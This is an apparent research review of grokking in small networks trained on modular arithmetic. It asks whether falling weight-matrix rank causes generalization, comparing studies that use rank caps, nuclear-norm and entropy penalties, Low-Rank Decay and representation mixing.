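Between step 4,000 and the end of training, the effective rank of W_in fell by 60% in the networks that generalized and by 15% to 23% in the seven that only memorized. The 15% fall was in the only one of those seven with the same weight decay as the networks that generalized. The next table compares networks with that weight decay at the same training step. It gives the number of directions holding 99% of the energy of W_in, with the number of networks in brackets.

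| Step | Before their onset | After their onset | Never generalizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 77 (17) | 43 (12) | 84 (1) |
| 12,500 | 72 (9) | 32 (20) | 86 (1) |
| 15,000 | 67 (8) | 22 (21) | 81 (1) |

All the networks in a row have had the same amount of training and the same weight decay, so neither can explain the gap in rank between them. Rank declines slightly in the middle of training among networks that have not yet generalized, which makes sense because rank starts to fall before generalization begins. The last column is the least reliable because it comes from one run.

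The timing is different in the attention-free MLP. It memorizes around step 9,100 and generalizes around step 12,600, with little variation between seeds. Its effective rank rises slightly through both events, first drops 1% below its peak about 6,400 steps after the onset, and falls fastest about 9,700 steps after it. The order was the same in all 45 runs on addition modulo 97, multiplication modulo 97 and addition modulo 113. The late growth of the leading directions causes this fall, which is only about 10% on the main task and has little in common with the transformer's.

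The MLP's strongest directions also take a long time to settle. Mehendale and Chopra compared the 89 strongest output directions of W_1 at various steps with those at step 100,000. The overlap was 0.84 at step 12,500, compared with 0.77 for unrelated subspaces of this size. It rose to 0.93 at step 20,000 and 0.98 at step 50,000. The network therefore gets 95% of the test pairs right long before these directions settle.

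### Circuit formation and cleanup

Test accuracy is a poor guide to what happens inside the network before the onset. Nanda and colleagues therefore devised two measures based on the key frequencies of the finished network:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the parts of the output that belong to the Fourier algorithm at the key frequencies remain. It falls as that algorithm starts to work.
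- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs after those parts have gone. A network that relies on memorization does well without them, so its excluded loss is low. The loss rises as the network comes to depend on the Fourier algorithm.

In the main run of "Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability", memorization took up the first 1,400 steps. Circuit formation followed, lasting until step 9,400. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall during this phase, but test loss stayed flat because the Fourier circuit was forming alongside the memorized solution. Test loss dropped only between steps 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorized solution was cleaned up. The embedding and the output map also concentrated sharply on a few frequencies during cleanup, which is how a fall in rank would appear in Fourier terms.

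Mehendale and Chopra calculated versions of both losses for their 29 networks and compared them with d_out, the number of directions needed to keep the outputs within 10%. The table gives the average time of each event relative to the onset.

| Event | Steps from the onset |
|---|---|
| Restricted loss halfway down | −1,966 |
| Excluded loss halfway up | −1,026 |
| d_out of W_out halfway down | −957 |
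| d_out of W_in halfway down | −862 |
| d_out of W_U halfway down | −741 |
| d_out of W_E halfway down | +26 |
| Effective rank of W_in falling fastest | +905 |

The network first forms a working circuit, and its outputs then stop depending on most of the directions in the later matrices, when test accuracy is about 60%. Three thousand steps before the onset, keeping the outputs within 10% takes 27 to 53 directions, depending on the matrix. At the onset, it takes 11 to 17. Mehendale and Chopra say this narrowing is cleanup, which is plausible because it happens while test accuracy is rising.

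Excluded loss is weaker evidence for that identification than it seems. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, it rose mostly during circuit formation and levelled off during cleanup. It is also an imperfect measure of remaining memorization. Five hundred steps before the onset, the average excluded loss in Mehendale and Chopra's networks was 16.6, whereas a network that gave all 97 answers equal probability would score only 4.6. The output without the key frequencies therefore favours wrong answers, and a further rise in excluded loss doesn't necessarily mean that the network has lost more memorized content.

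The last row of the table concerns the same matrix as the fourth, W_in, yet the outputs stop depending on many of its directions about 1,800 steps before its effective rank falls fastest. Slow weight decay can cause such a delay. Suppose a matrix has 74 equally strong directions, of which only 14 are useful, and gradients suddenly stop renewing the other 60. Under the transformer's usual settings, weight decay then halves their strength every 693 steps.

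| Halvings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 0 | 693 | 1,386 | 2,079 | 2,772 | 3,465 |
| Effective rank | 74 | 71 | 59 | 44 | 32 | 24 |

The effective rank barely changes during the first halving and falls fastest between the second and third, roughly 1,400 to 2,100 steps after the directions lost their support. This matches the measured delay more closely than expected from such a crude model, since real directions differ in strength and lose support gradually. Still, the model shows why a formula based on singular values can place an event well after it happened.

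Structure appears before the onset in other measurements too. In *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, Sivasankar (2026) trained two-layer transformers on multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113, with 20 seeds for each modulus. For each hidden unit, Sivasankar averaged the activity over all inputs with the same answer and found the strongest frequency in those averages. A network counted as synchronized once about half of its units shared a strongest frequency and kept sharing it for 500 steps. With the answers ordered by exponent, which turns multiplication into addition, the networks synchronized before the onset in 19 of 20 runs modulo 59, 17 of the 19 that synchronized modulo 97, and 13 of 20 modulo 113. The average leads were 1,960, 1,237 and 405 steps, respectively.

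When the same answers were listed in their ordinary order, synchronization came before the onset in only 2 of the 47 runs where it occurred. Whether structure appears to form before or after generalization can therefore depend on how a researcher orders the answers. Rank doesn't have this problem because reordering the answers doesn't change it.

An early lead is also weak evidence of cause. Sivasankar points out that memorization came before the onset in all 179 runs that generalized, on multiplication and six other tasks, and that it led by more on average than synchronization did. The time of synchronization was only weakly related to the time of the onset (pooled rank correlation 0.18). Truong cites an average lead of about 1,700 steps for modular addition, but that figure comes from an earlier version of Sivasankar's paper, and Sivasankar has withdrawn that version's causal and predictive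 claims.

*Geometric Compression in Grokking* (Lei and Xu, 2026) describes a similar sequence, according to Mehendale and Chopra's summary. It presents grokking as construction followed by compression, and tracks both through the network's Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. Construction fits the early fall in restricted loss, and compression fits the later fall in rank. However, output sensitivity and weight-matrix rank are different quantities, so they could in principle change at different times.

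### How long the embedding takes to settle

The steepest point of a fall in rank gives little information about when the fall ends. Truong tried to determine when it ends, using MLPs with a learned embedding on addition and multiplication modulo 59. Truong measured the overall size of the weights in an unconstrained network when it generalizes, then trained networks with the size held at a fixed multiple of that value, from 1.00 to 1.40 for addition and from 1.05 to 1.35 for multiplication. Each setting had six seeds and 200,000 training steps.

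Truong defined the onset as the first step with a median test accuracy of at least 90%. The embedding counted as settled once its median effective rank had covered 90% of the distance from its value at the onset to its final value. For example, an embedding whose rank fell from 50 to 7 would count as settled at about 11. The median delay between the onset and settling was 18,000 steps for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as the networks had taken to generalize.

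The delay depends heavily on how close to the final value counts as settled:

| Part of the fall still to come | Delay, addition | Delay, multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11,500 | 10,500 |
| 10% | 18,000 | 17,000 |
| 5% | 24,750 | 25,500 |

On addition, the remaining distance halves about every 6,500 steps. This is the pattern of a long exponential tail, which has no natural end. Truong treats a delay of at least 10,000 steps as the result that doesn't depend on the tolerance, and the delay is at least that long for all three tolerances in the table. But a looser tolerance would give a shorter delay, and the steepest fall could come much earlier. The definition of the onset matters less. Requiring 99% accuracy instead of 90% only lengthened the delay for addition from 18,000 to 20,000 steps.

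Because of this long tail, the rank measured at the onset can be far from that of the finished network. In Truong's MLPs, it was typically three to five times the final value. Networks that would later compress could also have nearly the same rank at the onset as networks that wouldn't. With the weights held at 1.00 times the reference size, the effective rank on addition was about 46 at the onset and 42 at the end. At 1.05 times, it was about 48 at the onset and 12 at the end. The network that ended at 42 never fully generalized, stalling at about 99% test accuracy.

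With ordinary weight decay instead of a fixed weight size, the median rank on addition was 37 at the onset and 18 at the end, so the onset figure overstated the final rank about twofold. Truong reports that Brown and colleagues saw a related pattern on modular division in 2022. The network's activations briefly occupied more dimensions as generalization began, then fewer than before.

Truong also trained one-layer transformers without normalization at seven fixed weight sizes, with three seeds each. The effective rank at the onset was typically 1.34 times its final value in the embedding and 1.48 times in the unembedding. The ratio was largest in W_out, at up to 3.6 for the smallest weight size. The embedding took a median of about 27,000 steps to settle after the onset. The exact delay is uncertain because only 16 of the 21 networks reached 90% test accuracy, and onset times for the same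 weight size ranged from about 1,000 steps to more than 100,000.

Truong's delay of 27,000 steps may not conflict with Mehendale and Chopra's 900, because their transformers trained for only 25,000 steps in total, too few to show such a long delay. Truong's transformers also learned more slowly. Their delay was about 0.63 times the time to the onset, which implies a typical onset around step 40,000, compared with an average of 11,914 in Mehendale and Chopra's runs.

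The difference also depends partly on which matrix is measured. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, the d_out of the embedding W_E reaches the halfway point of its fall at the onset, almost 900 steps after that of W_in, and keeps falling afterwards. W_E also has more weak directions. At the end of training, going from 95% to 99% of its energy takes more than 20 extra directions, compared with about five for W_in. These weak directions could shrink for a long time without visibly affecting accuracy.

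The plots of Yunis and colleagues also fit this sequence. They wrote that the onset of low-rank behaviour coincides with the drop in validation loss, and in Mehendale and Chopra's measurements the onset does come while the network is generalizing. Truong presents the long delay as a correction to their claim, but a fall in rank can start with generalization and still take tens of thousands of steps to finish.

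### How much of the fall comes before the onset?

Truong also calculated how much of the embedding's compression a network has completed when it generalizes:

share before the onset = (initial rank − rank at the onset) / (initial rank − final rank)

This comparison included an MLP, a one-layer transformer without normalization, and the same transformer with LayerNorm, all trained on addition modulo 59 with ordinary weight decay for up to 60,000 steps. LayerNorm subtracts the mean from the list of numbers at each position, divides the result by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. In a separate control, Truong normalized only the size of each embedding.

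| Network | Share before the onset | Rank at the onset relative to final rank |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, embedding size normalized | 0.90 | – |
| Transformer without normalization | 0.87 | about 1.5 |
| MLP | 0.66 | about 1.5 |
| Transformer with LayerNorm | 0.25 | about 3.2 |

Adding LayerNorm alone moved most of the compression from before the onset to after it. Truong tested whether this happens because normalization removes the effect of embedding size, which would let the network give correct answers before its embeddings have shrunk and compressed. After writing down what this explanation predicted, Truong ran a control that removes only the effect of embedding size. The control behaved like the transformer without normalization, so the explanation failed. The cause could still be subtracting the mean, the learned scale, or using normalization at several places in the network.

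The size of the LayerNorm effect is uncertain because this comparison used few seeds. The share also depends on when the network starts to generalize. With a decay setting of 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, the random starting weights have shrunk to 37% of their original size in a network that generalizes at step 1,000, and to almost nothing in one that generalizes at step 10,000. LayerNorm could therefore lower the share just by making a network generalize sooner, even if the learned part of the weights compressed as before.

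Truong's formula counts the decay of the starting weights as compression, but Mehendale and Chopra's main measure excludes it. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, 68% of the fall in W_in comes before the onset if the count begins at step 0, but only 37% does if it begins at the plateau after the early decay. The starting point therefore determines whether most of the compression in these transformers appears to come before or after generalization.

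The two studies agree fairly well when both measure the fall in the embedding's effective rank from step 0. About 78% of the fall comes before the onset in Mehendale and Chopra's networks, compared with 87% in Truong's transformer without normalization. The studies used different moduli, slightly different formulas for effective rank and different accuracy thresholds, so closer agreement would be surprising.

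The experiments of AlQuabeh and colleagues, in which the next layer compressed but the embedding didn't, are harder to reconcile with the other findings. Truong considers the conflict unresolved because nobody has compared the two sets of results using the same task, network and training method. AlQuabeh and colleagues used much weaker weight decay, between 0.001 and 0.005. At a learning rate of 0.001, even the stronger setting alone would only shrink the starting weights to 61% of their original size after 100,000 steps, which could keep the embedding's rank high. But this can't be the full explanation, because the next layer also started from random weights and still compressed.

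### A second, late collapse

A rank that has stopped falling may fall again. In Truong's MLPs with a decay setting of 0.5, the lowest in that comparison, the embedding's effective rank was about 22 at the onset and then plateaued. Well after the onset, the overall size of the weights roughly doubled and the effective rank collapsed to about 4.

The weights grow much as they do late in the training of Mehendale and Chopra's attention-free MLP. The same optimizer effect may be responsible, but this is a guess, and the rank falls far more here than in their MLP, where it fell by 10%.

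Truong normally takes the average over the last tenth of training as the final rank, and in these runs that period comes after the second collapse. A researcher who stopped training on the plateau would report almost no compression after the onset, instead of a more than fivefold fall in rank. Truong therefore recommends checking that the rank has levelled off before treating it as final, although the rank in these networks also levelled off before the second collapse.

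## Does low rank cause generalization?

Low rank alone doesn't make a network generalize, and forcing one matrix in the standard transformer to be low rank produces no measurable speed-up. The best evidence that low rank can help comes from an MLP whose layers were all low rank from the start. These two results are hard to reconcile, and most of the other experiments lack a control that would isolate the effect of rank.

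Low rank could plausibly cause generalization, because a network with few directions has less room to store unrelated pairs. DeMoss and colleagues suggest that a fall in complexity is the central mechanism behind grokking. But the order of events doesn't establish the cause. In the transformer, rank falls while test accuracy is rising. We would see this if low rank caused generalization, but also if weight decay was only removing a memorized solution that the network had stopped using.

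A better test changes the rank and holds everything else fixed. If low rank is sufficient, every network constrained to it should generalize. If it only helps, constrained networks should generalize sooner or more often than otherwise identical ones. If it is a by-product, imposing it early should not help generalization, and preventing it should not hurt.

### Capping the rank of one matrix

Mehendale and Chopra ran the most careful test of this kind. They replaced one matrix of the transformer with a product AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows, which limits its rank to r. They scaled the random starting values so that the entries of AB varied as much as those of the ordinary matrix. The control set r to 128, which imposes no limit. They ran each setting five times for 25,000 steps, and the mean onset includes only the runs that generalized.

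| Matrix written as AB | Limit on rank | Runs that generalized | Mean onset | Mean final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5 of 5 | 10,500 | 100% |
| W_in | none (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 99.6% |
| W_in | 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 98.4% |
| W_in | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 95.5% |
| W_in | 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 94.5% |
| W_in | 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 50.6% |
| W_E | none (control) | 5 of 5 | 18,050 | 100% |
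| W_E | 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 | 31.8% |
| W_E | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 83.1% |
| W_E | 16 | 0 of 5 | – | 11.9% |
| W_E | 8 | 0 of 5 | – | 13.7% |

A trained W_in needs about 13 directions, so rank limits of 16 to 32 still allow the usual solution. If low rank drove generalization, these networks should have generalized sooner, but none of the three limits lowered the mean onset. The limit of 8 is below what the solution needs, so its failures are weak evidence about cause. Capping the embedding's rank was worse, with only 5 of the 20 capped runs generalizing, compared with all 5 control runs. If the caps made no difference, such a split would arise by chance about once in 200 times.

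The onset times are much less precise than the table suggests. Across the 29 ordinary transformers that generalized, the onset had a standard deviation of about 4,100 steps, so the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 2,600 steps. The W_in experiment can therefore rule out a large speed-up, but not one of two or three thousand steps. The embedding results are noisy too. They show a limit of 24 as safer than a limit of 32, which makes little sense.

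Some of the failures may also be delays. The embedding control took 18,050 steps on average to generalize, with a standard deviation of 5,900, so a moderately slower network would not generalize before the cut-off at step 25,000. A network with a final accuracy of 12% could still have generalized later, because the transformers that did generalize averaged only 16% at 3,000 steps before their onset. The cut-off also makes the mean onsets of the capped networks look earlier than they should, because the average leaves out the slowest runs.

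A cap also constrains the network throughout training, not just at the end. An ordinary embedding starts with traces of all 48 frequencies, and training can strengthen whichever ones work best, whereas a rank-16 embedding starts with 16 random mixtures of them. Low rank might therefore be good for a finished network but bad earlier in training, before the key frequencies have emerged.

### Why the factorized control matters

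Writing a matrix as a product changes how it learns, even with no limit on its rank. If G is the gradient for W, a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes A by −ηGBᵀ and B by −ηAᵀG. Their product then changes by

−η(GBᵀB + AAᵀG)

plus a much smaller term in η². An ordinary matrix would change by −ηG. The extra factors BᵀB and AAᵀ favour directions that are already strong, as in deep linear networks. AdamW complicates the formula, but the factorized matrix still follows a different path from an ordinary one.

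In the attention-free MLP, this has an enormous effect. The table gives Mehendale and Chopra's results for three runs of each version.

| Form of W_1 | Mean onset | Mean final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matrix | 12,833 | 100% |
| AB, no limit (control) | 2,000 | 99.9% |
| AB, rank at most 64 | 2,667 | 100% |
| AB, rank at most 32 | 4,500 | 99.5% |
| AB, rank at most 16 | never | 55.3% |
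| AB, rank at most 8 | never | 27.8% |

The rank-32 network generalizes almost three times as fast as the ordinary one, but it takes more than twice as long as the factorized control. Comparing it only with the ordinary network would therefore make low rank appear to cause the speedup. When Mehendale and Chopra recorded accuracy every 50 steps instead of every 500, factorization alone made the MLP generalize 7.5 times sooner. It was 7.2 times sooner on multiplication modulo 97 and 8.4 times sooner on addition modulo 113.

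In the transformer, factorization seems to have the opposite effect, raising the mean onset from 10,500 steps to 14,100 for W_in and 18,050 for W_E. Mehendale and Chopra think weight decay explains the reversal. Decay on two factors acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product, and this penalty is negligible at the MLP's weight decay of 0.01 but strong at the transformer's 1. If they are right, extra pressure towards low rank slowed the transformer down. The evidence is suggestive at best, because with five runs the W_in slowdown could easily be chance.

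Under the same pressure, the transformer's control finished with about as low an effective rank as the capped matrices. The experiment therefore compares low rank from the first step with low rank that develops during training. It can test whether an early fall in rank helps, but it doesn't test what would happen to a transformer whose rank stayed high.

The MLP caps are weaker evidence against the causal claim because the ordinary MLP's outputs depend on nearly all its directions, so a cap removes some that it normally uses.

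### Penalties on the singular values

A penalty is less restrictive than a cap because the network can keep any direction that lowers the loss by more than it adds to the penalty. Mehendale and Chopra penalized the nuclear norm of the ordinary MLP's W_1 from the first step. With a penalty strength of 10⁻⁷, the effective rank had fallen to 78.5 by step 11,500, compared with 115.9 without the penalty. The penalized network still generalized, but at step 16,200 instead of 12,700, with little variation across five runs with the penalty and five without. By the end of training, its effective rank had risen again to 100.7.

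So an early fall in rank didn't make generalization happen sooner. However, the usable range of penalty strengths was narrow. A penalty about three times weaker didn't change when generalization began, and one three times stronger prevented learning. The nuclear norm also falls when all singular values shrink in proportion, so the delay in generalization may partly reflect smaller weights. A second network with equally small weights, but with the relative sizes of its singular values unchanged, would have separated the effect of lower rank from that of smaller weights.

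Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, found what looks like the reverse. They trained an MLP with a learned embedding on 40% of the pairs modulo 97 and found that a stronger nuclear-norm penalty made it generalize sooner. They also proved, under conditions on the loss near the starting weights, that the delay between memorization and generalization is proportional to

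1 / (learning rate × penalty strength)

if the penalty favours solutions that generalize. Once the training loss is close to zero, the penalty is almost the only thing still moving the weights, and it moves them by an amount proportional to that product at each step.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Mehendale and Chopra's MLP generalizes without a penalty. It began to generalize at 12,700 steps with no weight decay and at 13,400 with ten times the usual amount, so there was no slow, penalty-driven phase for a nuclear-norm penalty to shorten. In the experiments of Notsawo and colleagues, the penalty replaced weight decay, so it had to supply the pressure towards simple weights that weight decay normally provides. Penalizing the sum of squared weights or the sum of absolute weights worked as well. Their results therefore support the idea that some pressure towards simple weights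 speeds up generalization, but they don't show that it has to be pressure towards low rank.

Low rank clearly does cause generalization in matrix completion, which Notsawo and colleagues studied. They hid some of the entries of a 10-by-10 matrix of rank 2, gave the learner 70 measurements, and asked for the whole matrix. When the learner adjusts the entries directly, a hidden entry gets no gradient from the data, so ordinary weight decay shrinks it towards zero. A nuclear-norm penalty links the entries to one another and can recover the hidden ones, because few low-rank matrices fit the known entries. With their settings, the penalty removed about 0.00001 from each unneeded singular value per step, so one that started at 1 would take about 100,000 steps to disappear, a long delay like that of grokking. But the penalty succeeds because the target was built to have low rank, whereas modular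 addition also has solutions that use nearly every direction.

DeMoss and colleagues penalized the entropy of the singular values (the logarithm of the effective rank), which a network can't reduce just by shrinking all its weights. If pᵢ is a singular value's share of the total and H is the entropy, a small step down the penalty's slope changes that singular value by an amount proportional to

ln pᵢ + H

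This is positive when pᵢ is greater than 1 divided by the effective rank. For the singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, that threshold is about 0.30, so the penalty strengthens the first direction (share 0.5) and weakens the other three. The penalty is close to ideal for testing whether low rank matters.

DeMoss and colleagues always used the entropy penalty together with weight decay and noise in the weights. Networks trained with all three ended with the lowest rank in the study, but networks trained with weight decay and no entropy penalty also generalized. The experiment shows that the penalty makes networks more compressible, but not whether it helps them generalize.

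### Why weight decay can't reshape a scale-invariant matrix

A more specific argument for low rank applies to the many modern transformers that normalize their queries and keys, rescaling each to a standard length before comparing them. Doubling W_Q in such a transformer doubles every query, but the rescaling cancels the change. W_Q is therefore scale-invariant, meaning that multiplying it by any positive number leaves the network's outputs the same.

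Li (2026), in *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers*, argues that ordinary weight decay can't simplify such a matrix. Scale invariance means that the loss L satisfies L(αW) = L(W) for every α > 0. Differentiating both sides with respect to α and setting α = 1 gives

⟨∇L(W), W⟩ = 0

where the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The gradient is therefore at right angles to W. It can turn the matrix but has no component that lengthens or shortens it. Weight decay does the opposite. It multiplies W by 1 − ηλ, which shortens the matrix without turning it.

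Ordinary weight decay shrinks every singular value by the same factor, so a matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 keeps its effective rank of 3.36. Li proposes decaying the weights by subtraction instead. Subtracting 0.9 from each singular value leaves 3.1, 1.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which lowers the effective rank to 2.15. Once the network has memorized its training pairs and the gradient has vanished, ordinary decay can't change what a scale-invariant matrix does, but subtraction can still remove the directions with small singular values.

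The derivation is correct, but it describes a matrix that receives no gradient at all. Differentiating L(αW) = L(W) with respect to W instead gives

∇L(αW) = ∇L(W)/α

so halving the matrix doubles whatever gradient remains. Under plain gradient descent, that larger step also turns a matrix half as long, and the change in direction is four times as great. Weight decay thus makes a scale-invariant matrix learn faster as long as some gradient is left, and with cross-entropy there is always a little. Li acknowledges that decay can act indirectly in this way. It also acts in the usual way on matrices whose scale does affect the output.

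Removing scale does not necessarily leave a network stuck with a memorized solution. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes a spherical constraint that fixes lengths but not ranks, which prevents the network from using magnitude, and reports that this constraint eliminates the memorization phase.

### Low-Rank Decay

Li's method, Low-Rank Decay, subtracts a multiple of UVᵀ, the matrix with the same directions as W but with every singular value equal to 1:

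W ← W − ηλ (‖W‖/‖UVᵀ‖) UVᵀ

The ratio of sizes keeps the step in proportion to the matrix. Li compared Low-Rank Decay with ordinary decay in a two-layer transformer with normalized queries and keys, trained on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 97. The network with Low-Rank Decay passed 95% test accuracy within 3,000 steps, while the one with ordinary decay was still below 50%. Over the first 500 steps, the stable rank of the query and key matrices fell from about 35 to about 3 with Low-Rank Decay but stayed around 25 with ordinary decay.

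Li also tested a grid of eleven training-set sizes and six decay strengths. Low-Rank Decay succeeded over more of the grid than ordinary decay, mainly with 40% to 60% of the pairs. But the highest decay strength was 0.05, a twentieth of the value in the standard modular-addition transformer, and ordinary decay worked best near the top of the range. Stronger ordinary decay might therefore have closed much of the gap. The two methods also acted on different matrices. Ordinary decay included the embedding and unembedding, while Low-Rank Decay applied only to the attention and MLP matrices.

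The stable rank falls from 35 to 3 too quickly for the decay step to explain at the usual learning rate. Li doesn't report the learning rate, but with the common value of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.05, each decay step moves the matrix by 0.005% of its size, or at most 2.5% over 500 steps. For the stable rank to fall from 35 to 3, the strongest direction's share of the squared size has to rise from 3% to 33%, which means turning the matrix by at least 25 degrees, or moving it by about 45% of its size. Unless this run had a much higher learning rate or decay setting, the task's gradients must have caused most of the fall. Li's explanation also fits the timing poorly, because it concerns the period after memorization, when those gradients have vanished.

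Low rank in the query and key matrices isn't specific to generalization either, since Mehendale and Chopra also found it in transformers that only memorized. Li describes the work as a preliminary draft that needs repeated runs with different seeds and doesn't establish a causal link between low rank and generalization.

#### Do the small singular values shrink by a constant?

In practice, Low-Rank Decay doesn't subtract the same amount from every singular value. Finding UVᵀ exactly would take an SVD at every training step, so Li approximates it with a Newton–Schulz iteration. This divides W by its overall size to get X, then repeatedly replaces X by ½X(3I − XᵀX), where I is the identity matrix. The directions stay the same, and each singular value s becomes

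s(3 − s²)/2

which brings it closer to 1. But when s is small, s² is negligible and each repetition only multiplies s by 1.5. Starting from different values of s, the iteration gives:

| Singular value of X | After 5 repetitions | After 10 repetitions | Exact UVᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.06 | 1 |

After five repetitions, the smallest singular values are 7.6 times their original size, so the decay step removes the same percentage from each of them, as ordinary weight decay would. They shrink exponentially and never reach zero. The largest singular values lose a smaller percentage, so the rank still falls.

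How much faster the weak directions shrink depends on the number of repetitions, which Li describes only as small and fixed. At a stable rank of 35, the largest singular value of X is 0.17. Five repetitions raise it to 0.89, which is 5.3 times its original size. In percentage terms, the weakest directions then shrink only 1.4 times as fast as the strongest one. With ten repetitions, they shrink almost ten times as fast.

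Muon, an optimizer that applies a Newton–Schulz iteration to its updates, has the same limit. *Convergence of Practical Muon with Finite Newton-Schulz Iterations and Nesterov Momentum* (2026) notes that after any fixed number of iterations, the output goes to zero as the singular value does. Muon's coefficients amplify small singular values more than Li's do, by a factor of about 485 after five iterations according to *A Quadratic Lens on Muon's Polar Update* (2026). Even so, *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) finds that directions with singular values below about 0.003 end up at least ten times weaker than the strong ones.

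### Interfering with the representations

In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent low rank rather than impose it. They worked with the representations that a one-layer transformer passes to its output layer. These are activations, whose rank can change separately from that of the weights. For a sample of 512 training inputs, they computed the covariance matrix of the representations, took the entropy of its eigenvalue shares, and divided by the highest possible value. In ordinary training, this normalized entropy fell from about 0.78 to 0.61 by the time the network generalized, which corresponds to a drop from about 44 equally strong directions to 19.

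Truong and colleagues then mixed 10% of another input's representation into each representation throughout training. All ten networks still generalized, but about 5,000 steps later on average than the ten ordinary ones, which took 14,360 steps to reach 99% test accuracy. In another experiment, with 30 seeds, they also rescaled the weights to track their size in ordinary training. Of these networks, 28 generalized, about 8,300 steps later than ordinary ones. They conclude that the fall in entropy, not the size of the weights, mainly drives generalization.

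The delay is real, but mixing is a poor way to manipulate entropy. If the two inputs are unrelated, the mixed representations have the covariance

(0.9² + 0.1²) Σ = 0.82 Σ

where Σ is the covariance of the originals. Every eigenvalue shrinks by the same factor, so the shares and the entropy don't change. Mixing can affect the entropy only by altering what the network learns, and it alters this in an obvious way, because each answer now has to come from a representation contaminated by a different question. That could slow learning whatever happens to the entropy. Truong and colleagues themselves list changed gradients and changes in AdamW's running averages as possible side effects.

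They also report that mixing kept the entropy from falling below its usual threshold. If this held until the networks generalized, all ten generalized without the collapse that was supposed to be necessary. If it held only for a while, mixing delayed both the collapse and generalization, so we can't tell from this experiment which caused the other.

Their clearest result is that low rank is not sufficient for generalization. An MLP trained on addition modulo 41 memorized its training pairs, and its entropy dropped from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the transformer's threshold, but test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. The network had become low-dimensional, but its remaining directions had almost no correlation with the Fourier waves that solve the task.

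### Low rank in every layer

The strongest evidence that low rank helps comes from *Decomposed Learning* by Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025). They trained an MLP with a learned embedding on addition modulo 97 and wrote each of its three weight matrices as UΣVᵀ. Before training, they truncated this product to a chosen share of full rank, then trained all three factors. At 12.5% of full rank, the embedding and output matrices had rank 12 and the hidden layer had rank 16. The table gives the average number of epochs (passes through the training data) that ten networks took to reach their best test accuracy.

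| Network | 50% of pairs for training | 65% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matrices | 37,886 | 15,303 | 8,050 |
| UΣVᵀ, full rank | 15,270 | 4,145 | 495 |
| UΣVᵀ, 50% of full rank | 11,828 | 3,512 | 720 |
| UΣVᵀ, 25% of full rank | 3,646 | 548 | 234 |
| UΣVᵀ, 12.5% of full rank | 754 | 447 | 182 |

Factorization by itself again speeds up an MLP. But this study has a full-rank factorized control, and the low-rank networks learned much faster than it did. With half the pairs used for training, cutting the rank to an eighth made learning 20 times faster. The ordinary network's figures exaggerate its delay, because it often fell just short of 100% accuracy, and its best epoch could then fall anywhere late in training. The factorized networks all reached 100%, so this doesn't affect the comparison between them.

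The result contradicts the pattern in Mehendale and Chopra's experiments and is based on more runs per setting. One difference may be how many matrices had a rank cap. A transformer with a low-rank W_in can still store memorized pairs in full-size matrices elsewhere. In the MLP of Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, every layer was narrow, and the number of trainable values fell from 127,419 at full rank to 15,955 at the lowest rank. Having fewer parameters could make memorization harder even if rank itself had no effect.

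Smaller starting weights are another possible explanation. Truncating a random matrix to an eighth of its rank keeps only about a quarter to a third of its squared size, and Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams don't mention scaling the result back up. Their low-rank networks probably started with smaller weights as well as fewer directions. Large starting weights are a known cause of delayed generalization, so smaller ones could account for part of the speed-up. Mehendale and Chopra avoided this problem by matching the variance of the entries.

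Weight decay also differed, at 0.01 in this MLP and 1 in the transformer. The transformer's decay already produces low-rank matrices, so capping their rank has little further effect. An MLP with weak decay may take a very long time to remove its extra directions, and starting without them could save most of that time.

### Sufficient, helpful or a by-product?

The studies that forced weights towards low rank differ in nearly every respect that matters:

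| Study | Matrices | Method | Runs per setting | Comparison | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehendale and Chopra, transformer | W_in or W_E | Cap | 5 | Factorized, full rank | No sooner, often fails |
| Mehendale and Chopra, MLP | W_1 | Cap | 3 | Factorized, full rank | Later |
| Mehendale and Chopra, MLP | W_1 | Nuclear-norm penalty | 5 | No penalty | Later |
| Li | Attention and MLP | Low-Rank Decay | No repeats reported | Weak ordinary decay | Sooner |
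| Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams | All | Cap | 10 | Factorized, full rank | Much sooner |

Low rank is not sufficient for generalization. Two of the five transformers with W_in capped at rank 16 failed to generalize in the time available, as did all five with the embedding capped at rank 16. The network has to keep the right directions, and a rank cap only limits how many it can keep. Low rank isn't necessary for the task either, because the attention-free MLP generalizes perfectly at nearly full rank.

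Whether low rank helps generalization seems to depend on the network. I trust the two studies with factorized controls most, but they disagree. Low rank probably helps when it makes memorization difficult throughout the network and training would otherwise be slow to remove the extra directions. It probably doesn't help when the network can memorize in other parts of the network, or when strong weight decay already removes those directions. Repeating the MLP experiment with starting weights of equal size, and with rank capped in one layer at a time, would test most of this.

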